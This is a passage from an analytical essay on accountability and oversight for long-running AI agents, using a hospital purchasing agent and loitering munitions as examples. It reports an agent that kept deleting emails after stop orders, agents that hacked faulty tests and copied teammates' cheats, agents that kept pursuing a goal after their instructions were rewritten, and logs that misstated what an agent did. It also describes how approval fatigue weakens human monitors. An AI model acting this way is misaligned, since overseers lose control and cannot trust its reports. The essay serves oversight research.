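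Answering, in this sense, means giving one's reasons. The leader might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or she might offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known. She can be blamed only if she can do neither. Even if she can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, the people whose interests she had to protect can still demand an answer, and she may then have to acknowledge the harm or apologise.

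The third premise looks the weakest. Baum and colleagues add that a token effort doesn't count, and that a principal must not use a system that nobody can properly oversee. Even so, the head of purchasing might also owe his suppliers a telephone number for reaching a human, and providing one doesn't obviously count as writing or inspecting an agenda. Without this premise, Baum and colleagues could no longer claim that directing the agent in advance is all the obligation involves. But the duty to answer would remain, since it requires only the obligation and the earlier opportunity.

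Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, credits Duff with the idea that people can be morally answerable without fault. In his own version, set out in *AI and Responsibility*, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would disrespect the family if he said that the death had nothing to do with him. They can ask him what happened, and it may be enough for him to answer that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener offers his account as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it.

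The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver. He thinks people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, for example if it would make sense for them to review how they decide and change something. A faultless driver has nothing to change. Shoemaker adds that people are answerable only if they had access to the reasons against what they did and so could have responded to them at the time, which is impossible when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

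Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond but distinguishes two kinds. The driver had no chance to respond when the child ran out, but he had an earlier chance when he checked his brakes and chose his speed. He took those precautions for the same reason that counts against running people over. A principal has the same kind of earlier chance each time she writes or revises her agenda.

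This reply explains why the driver must answer for his precautions. It is less clear whether he must also answer for the death, because Shoemaker could say that he used his earlier chance perfectly and nothing remains to discuss. The family's claim to hear from him seems to be the stronger argument, but it only partly applies to AI agents. A patient injured by a catheter that the agent bought may well want to hear from the head of purchasing, but a supplier who lost a €300 order probably just wants the money.

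Who must pay is a separate question from who must answer for the decision. Under strict liability in law, a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were, whereas someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took due care. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) favours strict liability and places responsibility entirely on the humans who configure an agent, so that firms can't escape it by pointing to the agent's autonomous reasoning. The two approaches are compatible if the hospital pays the patient's damages and the head of purchasing explains what he did.

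### Blameless harm, a negligent principal or a faulty system

Baum and colleagues divide the possible cases according to what went wrong, and each has a counterpart at the hospital.

An AI agent orders catheters from an approved supplier with a perfect record, and one batch injures a patient. The agent's agenda was reasonable, and the head of purchasing had inspected its work. He owes an explanation for the harm, but nobody should blame him.

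A negligent principal might leave honesty out of his instructions, and the agent might then invent rival offers to push prices down. Or he might require honesty but read none of the agent's emails for three weeks. Baum and colleagues call the first a failure of specification and the second a failure of inspection, and either may expose him to blame.

If the agenda forbids the agent to reveal stock levels and he checks its work regularly, but it reveals them anyway, the manufacturer has to answer for the disclosure. It built a faulty system that either could not process the instruction properly or did not follow it.

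It may be hard to tell whether the principal or the system was at fault. If the agent told a supplier that the hospital was "keen to order soon", the instruction may have been too vague or the agent may have ignored it. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* describes such explanations as a mirage produced after the event, and recommends relying on records that the surrounding software made at the time.

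Luck also remains a factor. Two hospitals could use the same agenda, and only one might have a supplier whose factory burns down. Baum and colleagues accept that luck can affect whether the head of purchasing has a justification, an excuse or neither, but they hold that he owes an answer in any case.

They leave out cases with several principals, several interacting agents, or an institution as the principal. The hospital is an institution, and its agent may recruit helpers, so the division fits this case only roughly.

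More than one party may be answerable for the same harm. In one of Kiener's examples, a car crashes because its software speeds up during a brief gap in the fog and its owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must both answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible. At the hospital, the same reasoning could apply to the head of purchasing, the manufacturer, the finance department and whoever approved the supplier.

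Kiener sees a dilemma in having so many people to ask. Demanding an answer from everyone is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Baum and colleagues consider the problem manageable, since it only concerns the order in which to ask people. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to start with those who bear more responsibility. He also argues that a suitably placed person can volunteer to answer, which lets others hold that person to account without injustice. A commander or a head of purchasing could volunteer when activating the system, but only if they are really free to decline.

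### Does activation create a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a person near it can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person near the system similarly protects the reputation of the technology and, often, of the people who designed and managed it.

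Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with a filter. Within two weeks a newspaper headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. The plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing 228 people. American reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other aircraft.

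In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video. As at Three Mile Island, human error was probably one of the causes, but it drew attention away from the others.

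Some accidents do not create a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could tell that something was wrong only from patients' reports of pain. Elish expects crumple zones to appear soon after a widely reported accident, when people are looking for an explanation.

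A person who activates an agent is exposed to this kind of blame. The log shows who activated it and when, and activation may have been the last human decision before the harm. Journalists can find the head of purchasing more easily than the engineer who made the agent too willing to please sellers. But the head of purchasing could have taken a week to decide, while the pilots of Flight 447 had minutes to act amid contradictory alarms. If he understood the agent and the hospital's situation, set the agent's limits and could have refused to activate it, it is fair to question him first.

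*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) requires that the people who bear responsibility have both discretion and reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion. The commander with the finished plan is in that position, as is the head of purchasing whose board has dismissed the buyers. So front-loaded control creates a crumple zone at activation when an organisation asks someone to sign but doesn't let them decide whether to start.

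The duty to answer even when not at fault could make this worse. Baum and colleagues separate answering from blame, but a newspaper may still blame the person who comes forward to explain, who is an easy target. Placing all responsibility on whoever configures the agent carries a similar risk if it falls on individuals. At the hospital, it could fall on an IT employee who entered limits the finance department had chosen.

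Baum and colleagues concede that written agendas and inspection records can give the appearance of control when nobody is exercising it. A signed activation form can do the same, and after an accident it becomes evidence against the person who signed. The form would be fairer if it recorded who had set each bound, what the signer knew about the agent's failures, and what would have happened if he had refused. If the board left him no way to refuse, its members decided to start the agent, and they should sign the form themselves.

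## How time and changed circumstances weaken an authorization

The head of purchasing can make a well-informed decision to start his agent and find three weeks later that he would no longer make it. His authorization is stale because the facts behind it have changed and no human has reconsidered the decision. This problem is different from gaps in the original specification, because even a complete specification can go out of date.

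### What can change

Circumstances can change after an authorization is given. While the munition circles, a column of refugees may enter a search area that was empty in the morning's pictures. A manufacturer may recall a type of catheter on day 12, and the hospital's agent will keep buying it until somebody updates the approved list.

The principal's wishes can change. After the launch, the commander may learn that a ceasefire begins in an hour. She no longer wants the radars destroyed, although nothing in the search area has changed, and without a radio link she can't call the munition off. Similarly, the hospital's board may decide on day 10 to close a ward while the agent is still stocking up for patients who will no longer be coming.

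The agent itself can change, whereas the munition normally hits its target with the same software it had at launch. An AI agent's underlying model usually stays the same during a run too, but its behaviour also depends on its context, the text the model receives at each step. By day 30 the purchasing agent's context may include weeks of messages from salespeople and be missing some of its instructions. The head of purchasing can learn about the recall from the manufacturer and about the ward from the board, but he has to examine the agent itself to find out whether it still has his instructions.

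### A simple model of decay

A simple model shows how the risk grows with time. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and that one change is enough to make the authorization stale. The chance that it is stale after t days is

1 − exp(−rt).

With one change every 20 days on average, r is 0.05. The chance is then 30% after 7 days and 78% after 30.

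Now suppose that only a scheduled review, every T days, corrects a stale authorization. The share of time that the agent spends acting on one is the average of the first formula over the interval:

1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT).

This gives about 16% with weekly renewal and 48% with monthly renewal. For short intervals, the share is close to rT/2 because a change falls on average halfway between two reviews. Halving the interval therefore roughly halves the stale time but doubles the number of reviews.

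The chance that an authorization is stale depends only on the rate of relevant changes multiplied by the time elapsed. If relevant changes on the battlefield occur every 80 minutes on average, the commander's authorization has a 78% chance of being stale after two hours, the same as the hospital's after 30 days.

The model leaves out several things. Real changes tend to cluster, as when an epidemic raises consumption, prices and delivery times in the same week. If the average number of changes stays the same, clustering keeps an authorization sound for longer than the formula implies, but then several assumptions fail together. The agent also causes changes. When it buys up a supplier's stock, it alters the market in which the head of purchasing authorized it to act, and a busier agent does this faster. The model also treats every relevant change as equally serious, although a product recall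 matters more than a new delivery day. Finally, nobody at the hospital knows r, though staff could estimate it roughly from a log of past surprises.

### What the landmine rules require

Armies have long used mines, a much simpler weapon that acts unattended for months or years. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. The soldier who lays it decides only once, but it can still explode after the front has moved and farmers have returned. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which belongs to the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, limits how long some mines may stay active.

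Its numerical limits cover anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or by artillery, rocket or similar means. Designers must ensure that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up called self-deactivation, in which a component such as a battery runs out irreversibly and leaves the mine inoperable. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and the maximum of 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them so that no more than 10 still work after 120 days.

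The treaty thus allows for the possibility that expiry fails by setting a maximum failure rate and requiring a second mechanism that works differently. The hospital could likewise give the agent credentials that expire on day 30 and also have the bank close the agent's account to new payments that night.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless the army marks the area, keeps civilians out with a fence or similar protection, and has military personnel monitor it. The army must also clear the mines before abandoning the area, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept these duties. A mine that throws its fragments in one direction needs no marking or fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed it is right beside it and personnel keep civilians away. In effect, the army can choose between a weapon that expires and one that people continue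 to guard. An expiry date is likewise more necessary for an agent that nobody watches than for one whose work a buyer follows all day.

Scattered mines other than anti-personnel mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, have no fixed lifespan in days. As far as feasible, they must have a back-up that stops them from working once they no longer serve the military purpose they were placed for. This rule is closer to what a commander wants, because it ties the end of the authorization to the reason for it. But a mine can't detect that a retreat has made it pointless, so its designer has to turn "no longer useful" into a period of time. Software can directly check whether some reasons still hold, for example that a ward is still open.

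The protocol also requires armies to record how many scattered mines they laid, of what type, when, and with what self-destruction period. According to UNODA's summary in *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the government that controls the territory must clear the mines after active hostilities end. A hospital needs a similar register of running agents, because a new head of purchasing can't stop a run she doesn't know about.

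Expiry does not prevent harm before the deadline, so a mine due to self-destruct on day 30 can still kill a farmer on day 10. Many governments considered the protocol too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate convention that bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

### Goals that drift

Unlike a mine, an AI agent may reinterpret its task while it waits. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. News articles and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders then pushed the agent towards the other goal but contained no instruction to change. The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.2.

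Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, depending on the model, when a plain instruction told the agents to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. An instruction stressing that the goal was the "one and only" one reduced drift substantially. All four models drifted to some extent, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) in the hardest setting.

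Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation with an emphatic instruction to maximise profits, and found practically no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. But when they had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several kept investing in the wrong stocks, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. An inherited history had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

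A history of sound work can also make an agent keep pursuing a goal that its principal has given up. In another of their tests, an agent pursued profits for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting did well. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, after the board closes a ward, the head of purchasing shouldn't assume that editing a line in the agenda has changed what the agent does. He could check its next few orders, or end the run and start a new one.

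### Instructions lost in a summary

The harness summarises an agent's history when it approaches the context's maximum length, a step called compaction, and the summary can lose a prohibition.

This is apparently how Summer Yue of Meta lost her emails. In an explanation quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, she says she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". She sent three messages telling the agent to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. Yue was not sure her explanation was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*,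 she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and thought she might have missed one. If she is right about the cause, her weeks of trials could not have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

The case prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, to run 100 sessions in which an agent based on the openly available model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under a similar instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

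Wang and colleagues also planted instructions of this kind in long conversations and work records. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Marking an instruction as important helped a little. When a separate small model read only the user's messages and kept a list of standing instructions, over 90% of the instructions survived, and a model that received the list followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. This method is easy to add because it leaves the summary unchanged and puts the list at the end.

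Most of the models that wrote those summaries were small or openly available. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger ones on programming tasks that took hours. The agents had to recreate existing programs under three rules: they could not copy the original, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, about two from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Rules were lost even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints. Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have no source to restore it from.

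In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing rules to compaction can't explain why it started. Frequent compaction also did not noticeably lower the scores of the two models with the longest contexts for which there was enough data. Good results therefore don't show that an agent kept its rules, since it could get them after losing every rule.

Summaries lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its own files. Similarly, the purchasing agent can see from the stock system that it is supposed to buy gloves, but not that it is supposed to keep stock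 levels secret.

### Long simulated jobs

Principals also authorize an agent based on its performance in a trial, which is usually much shorter than the job. Simulated businesses give some idea of what happens later. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days. Each model ran the shop three times under each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% of the average net assets achieved by three people who had never run such a shop before.

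Many agents also worked irregularly. The researchers measured the share of scheduled working sessions in which an agent took at least one action, using each run's worst 30-day period. The human participants acted in every session. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 45% under one harness and 32% under the other, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 11% and 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99% under one harness, so long idle spells aren't inevitable. A two-week trial could easily miss such a spell.

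*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, each of which managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five earned less than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. They had trouble turning feedback into better policies, even though they could keep a permanent notebook. Notes are still important in such jobs. In *YC-Bench* (2026), which simulates a start-up over a year, an agent sees only its last 20 turns, so it repeats costly mistakes with hostile clients if it fails to write down which ones they are.

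In these results, an agent may do badly because it lost track of the task or because it was never good at running a shop, and final assets alone can't show which. The idle spells are somewhat better evidence of change during a run, although an agent that was idle all year would score just as low. In either case, the head of purchasing can infer rather little about the fourth week from good work in the first fortnight.

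### Cheating picked up from teammates

An agent's context may also fill up with other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the rate was 94% among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted and 4% among those who had seen only honest work.

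Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Cheating also carried over to a second problem, for which the record was empty. The cheating rate there was 70% if agents had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% if they had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

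Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to tasks such as buying gloves.

But the experiments show that an agent can go from rarely breaking a rule to usually breaking it while its model and instructions stay the same. If the hospital's two purchasing agents share a record of approved orders, and one splits an order to avoid competing bids, the other might learn from the recorded approval to do the same. The head of purchasing would have authorized both agents based on trials in which each worked alone.

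Some results suggest remedies. An honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced cheating to 20% when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, but only to 82% when it had, so the timing of a warning matters. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the effect of the earlier cheat largely disappeared (39% against 32%), which is a reason to start a new agent at each renewal instead of letting the old one continue.

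### Expiry, renewal and suspension

A fixed expiry date is the simplest remedy because it works even if nobody notices a problem. It ends the run whether the cause of trouble is a recall, a change of mind or a lost instruction. It also ends runs that are going well. If the purchasing agent stops halfway through a negotiation, the hospital may lose the offer, and repeated interruptions will probably lead somebody to propose a longer limit, such as 90 days. A limit that long does little, since at one change every 20 days most authorizations are already stale by day 30.

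Renewal, a fresh human decision to let the run continue, keeps the good runs going but costs staff time. If each review costs c, each day on a stale authorization costs h, and the interval is fairly short, the cheapest interval is about

T = √(2c / (rh)).

If r is still 0.05, a review costs €200 and each stale day costs €400, the hospital should hold a review every four to five days. If changes came four times as often, it should review about twice as often.

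All of this assumes that the reviewer finds whatever has changed, but when renewal becomes routine, people start to approve without looking. The table extends the illustrative model to reviewers who recognise a stale authorization only some of the time, and shows the long-run share of time during which the agent acts on a stale authorization.

| Renewal | Reviewer always recognises it | Half the time | One time in five |
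|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| Weekly | 16% | 35% | 61% |
| Monthly | 48% | 71% | 87% |

If each review catches one stale authorization in five, weekly renewal is worse than careful monthly renewal. Daily renewal does about as well as careful weekly renewal but requires seven times as many approvals. The hospital would do better to renew less often and require the reviewer to check each assumption: that the approved list is current, the wards are the same, the board still wants three weeks' stock, and the agent can still reproduce its restrictions.

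Starting a new agent at each renewal restores the full instructions and discards whatever the old agent picked up, including useful knowledge such as which supplier delivers late. Somebody can pass on the old agent's notes to preserve that knowledge, but the notes can also carry over errors.

Suspension triggers pause a run when a stated assumption fails. Baum and colleagues propose an agenda that covers such escalation conditions, including tripwires and uncertainty thresholds. The head of purchasing could suspend the run if weekly consumption differs from the forecast by more than a quarter, if a manufacturer recalls a product on the list, or if the agent's supplier installs a new model. A trigger can pause the run within minutes, whereas a weekly review would let the agent keep buying recalled catheters for three or four days on average.

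But someone has to identify the assumption and find a way to measure it. Software can compare consumption with a forecast, but it can't readily detect that the board has changed its mind unless the board's secretary is responsible for entering the change. The triggers should also run outside the agent, because if the agent's summary has dropped a restriction, it may have dropped the trigger too.

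The main ongoing problem with triggers is false alarms. Suppose the hospital sets ten triggers, and each has a 1% chance of going off on any day for no good reason. The hospital can expect three needless suspensions in 30 days, with a 95% chance of at least one. Staff who have restarted the agent three times for nothing will probably restart it the fourth time too, even if that alarm is genuine. Genuine alarms also tend to come at bad times because changes cluster. Many triggers will tend to go off in the first week of an epidemic, suspending the agent when the wards most need supplies.

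A suspension need not stop all of an agent's work, however. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that military AI agents report their state at scheduled checkpoints. If no human confirms a checkpoint, the agent may take only reversible actions until someone does. Under this rule, the purchasing agent could keep comparing prices and drafting orders while it waits, but if a ward was nearly out of gloves, a person would still need to place the order.

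Sahoo also suggests an irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent pauses until a human authorizes it again. If the hospital scored a price inquiry at 0, an ordinary order at 0.2 and a 90-day contract at 1, a budget of 5 would last for 25 orders or five contracts. The agent could run for weeks if it did little, but would stop within a week if it suddenly began signing a contract a day. Sahoo illustrates these ideas with an invented surveillance mission and has not tested them in a real one. The scores would also be hard to set, since even an email might deserve a 1 if it revealed a shortage.

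## Runtime oversight: watching, approving and stopping

Checkpoints and renewals bring a human back into a run at times fixed in advance. Between those times, a person may also watch the agent, approve its actions, answer its questions or stop the run. How much this adds to front-loaded control depends on what the person can see, how quickly they must act, and what the agent does if they don't respond.

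### Four acts

| Act | What the human must see | How fast they must act | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The proposed action and enough background to judge it | Before the opportunity passes, for example before an offer lapses | The agent waits |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | The agent's actions as they happen, and signs that one is wrong | Before the action takes effect, sometimes within seconds | The agent carries on |
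| Answering an escalation | The agent's question and the facts behind it | Before the deadline for an answer | The agent waits, drops the matter or goes ahead, as the specification provides |
| Stopping the run | A reason to stop, and a list of unfinished work | Before the next harmful action | The run continues until it expires or reaches a cap |

The last column matters most when the person overseeing the agent is away. If the head of purchasing is ill, an agent that needs his approval buys nothing, and a ward may run out of gloves. An agent that he only monitors keeps buying, even if the manufacturer has recalled the gloves. For escalations, he can choose case by case what happens if he doesn't answer. A question about a new supplier can lapse, because there are other suppliers, but a warning that stock has fallen below one week's supply should go to a colleague.

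Monitoring is the most demanding of the four, since the person has to pick out one bad action among many good ones. The person knows where to look when a case is escalated, but that happens only if the specification contains a trigger for it.

Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's laboratory, describe six dimensions of human control over military AI in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. These are how far a person is free to choose, can change the system's behaviour, has time to decide, understands the situation, understands the system, and can predict what it will do. Someone who is present but has too little time, understanding or influence has only "nominal" control. Live supervision may not be feasible if an enemy cuts communications, the system has to respond too fast, one person has too many systems to supervise, or the information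 is too complex to take in. The first of these problems applies to a munition without a radio link. The purchasing agent has a working connection and can usually wait for an answer, so its supervisor's main difficulty is the number of actions.

### Two and a half hours or fifteen minutes

Suppose the agent takes 300 actions a day, counting emails, price searches and orders. If the head of purchasing approves each one and spends 30 seconds on it, he needs

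300 × 30 seconds = 9,000 seconds,

or two and a half hours. Over a 30-day run that comes to 75 hours, nearly two working weeks. Thirty seconds is long enough to read a short email, but not to compare it with the stock records or with what the agent told the same supplier last week. At three minutes each, the approvals would take 15 hours a day.

If he reviews only the five largest orders, at three minutes each, he needs 15 minutes a day. He has time to check the supplier, the price and the quantity, so he probably judges these orders better than under the first scheme. But he doesn't see the other 295 actions. One of them may be an email telling a supplier that the hospital has almost run out of catheters. Others may be small orders that together exceed the threshold for competing bids. He also doesn't see what the agent failed to do, such as reply to a cheaper offer, or what it promised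 while negotiating the five orders.

A random sample would reveal some of this. Reading ten of the other 295 actions, at 30 seconds each, adds five minutes a day. If the agent sends one improper email, the chance that it is in that day's sample is 10 in 295, or 3.4%. If the agent sends five every day, the chance of seeing at least one is 16% on any day, 70% within a week and over 99% within a month. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated disclosures, but it will probably miss a single one, and in both cases the supplier has already read the email. These figures assume that he recognises every improper email he reads.

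### Air-defence crews

People in armed forces have supervised fast automatic systems for decades. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. One unit's system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew decided to fire, but they had little time to check and relied mostly on that classification.

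Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, draws on research with Tom Watts that covered these two shootdowns and three of civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Bode identifies three difficulties that contributed to such failures. Operators who used to control the weapon now supervise it, so they have too little to do until they suddenly have to act very quickly. The systems have become so complex that operators struggle to follow what the systems are doing. Operators also often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. The French Crotale system, for example, detects and tracks targets automatically and gives its operator limited time to override the choice of sensor.

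Bode concludes that armed forces kept a human in these systems but accepted a reduced role for that person, and that decades of use have helped make this seem appropriate. The five failures show that a human's presence did not guarantee a second, independent judgement, though they can't show how often crews have prevented a wrongful launch. An AI agent that waits for approval removes the time pressure, but not the other two difficulties. If the head of purchasing is asked about a shortage after two weeks with nothing to decide, he first has to work out what the agent has been doing.

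### How people supervise their agents

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues oversaw their agents by configuring them, planning with them, monitoring them live and reviewing the results. They talked most about reviewing and rarely monitored. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who looked at its log mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

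Correcting an agent in the middle of a task often failed. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track even with the right information, and had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. Reviewing finished work was laborious too, because the developers hadn't written the code. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts. Some developers saved time by assuming that an agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests, though one of them read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The interviews date from July and August 2025, however, and agents now work for much longer at a time.

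Usage data from Anthropic suggest that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, replace some approval with monitoring. New users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the same research, reports that the share rises to over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in 9% of turns (rounds of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. The agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, so escalation is a substantial part of oversight in practice. These figures don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

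Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve a large majority. But 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

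The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that people use their judgement more when asked about the direction of the work than when asked about its hundredth step.

### Planted errors

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous actions people overlook. To measure that, researchers have to plant a dangerous action and see who catches it. Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with an agent. Once in each session, researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in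 a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds per approval, the head of purchasing would reach his fiftieth after 25 minutes.

Anthropic also ran the 1,053 commands through an automated check, a program that classifies actions as safe or risky, and it blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have let 110 commands through, compared with 116 under the automated check alone, so the human reviewers added very little on these commands.

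Anthropic sells the product and benefits if users let it work without interruptions. The testers also worked in a test environment where a dangerous command couldn't harm anything of their own, and people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

More time per decision helps reviewers, but they still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

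In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but in 23 cases their extra checks were general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its work. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing cancelled charges would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

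Better programmers found more defects (57% among the advanced, 17% among beginners), but experience with agents made no measurable difference. If that carries over to purchasing, the hospital should choose a reviewer who knows catheters over one who knows AI. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and one of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

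A clearer display of an agent's work may help people review it faster but not better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and agents compared the cost of annual passes and day tickets to an aquarium for a family, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

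### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

In the first of those studies, one person asked an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the shopping cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained two. The person could easily have found the mistake by looking at the cart instead of the log.

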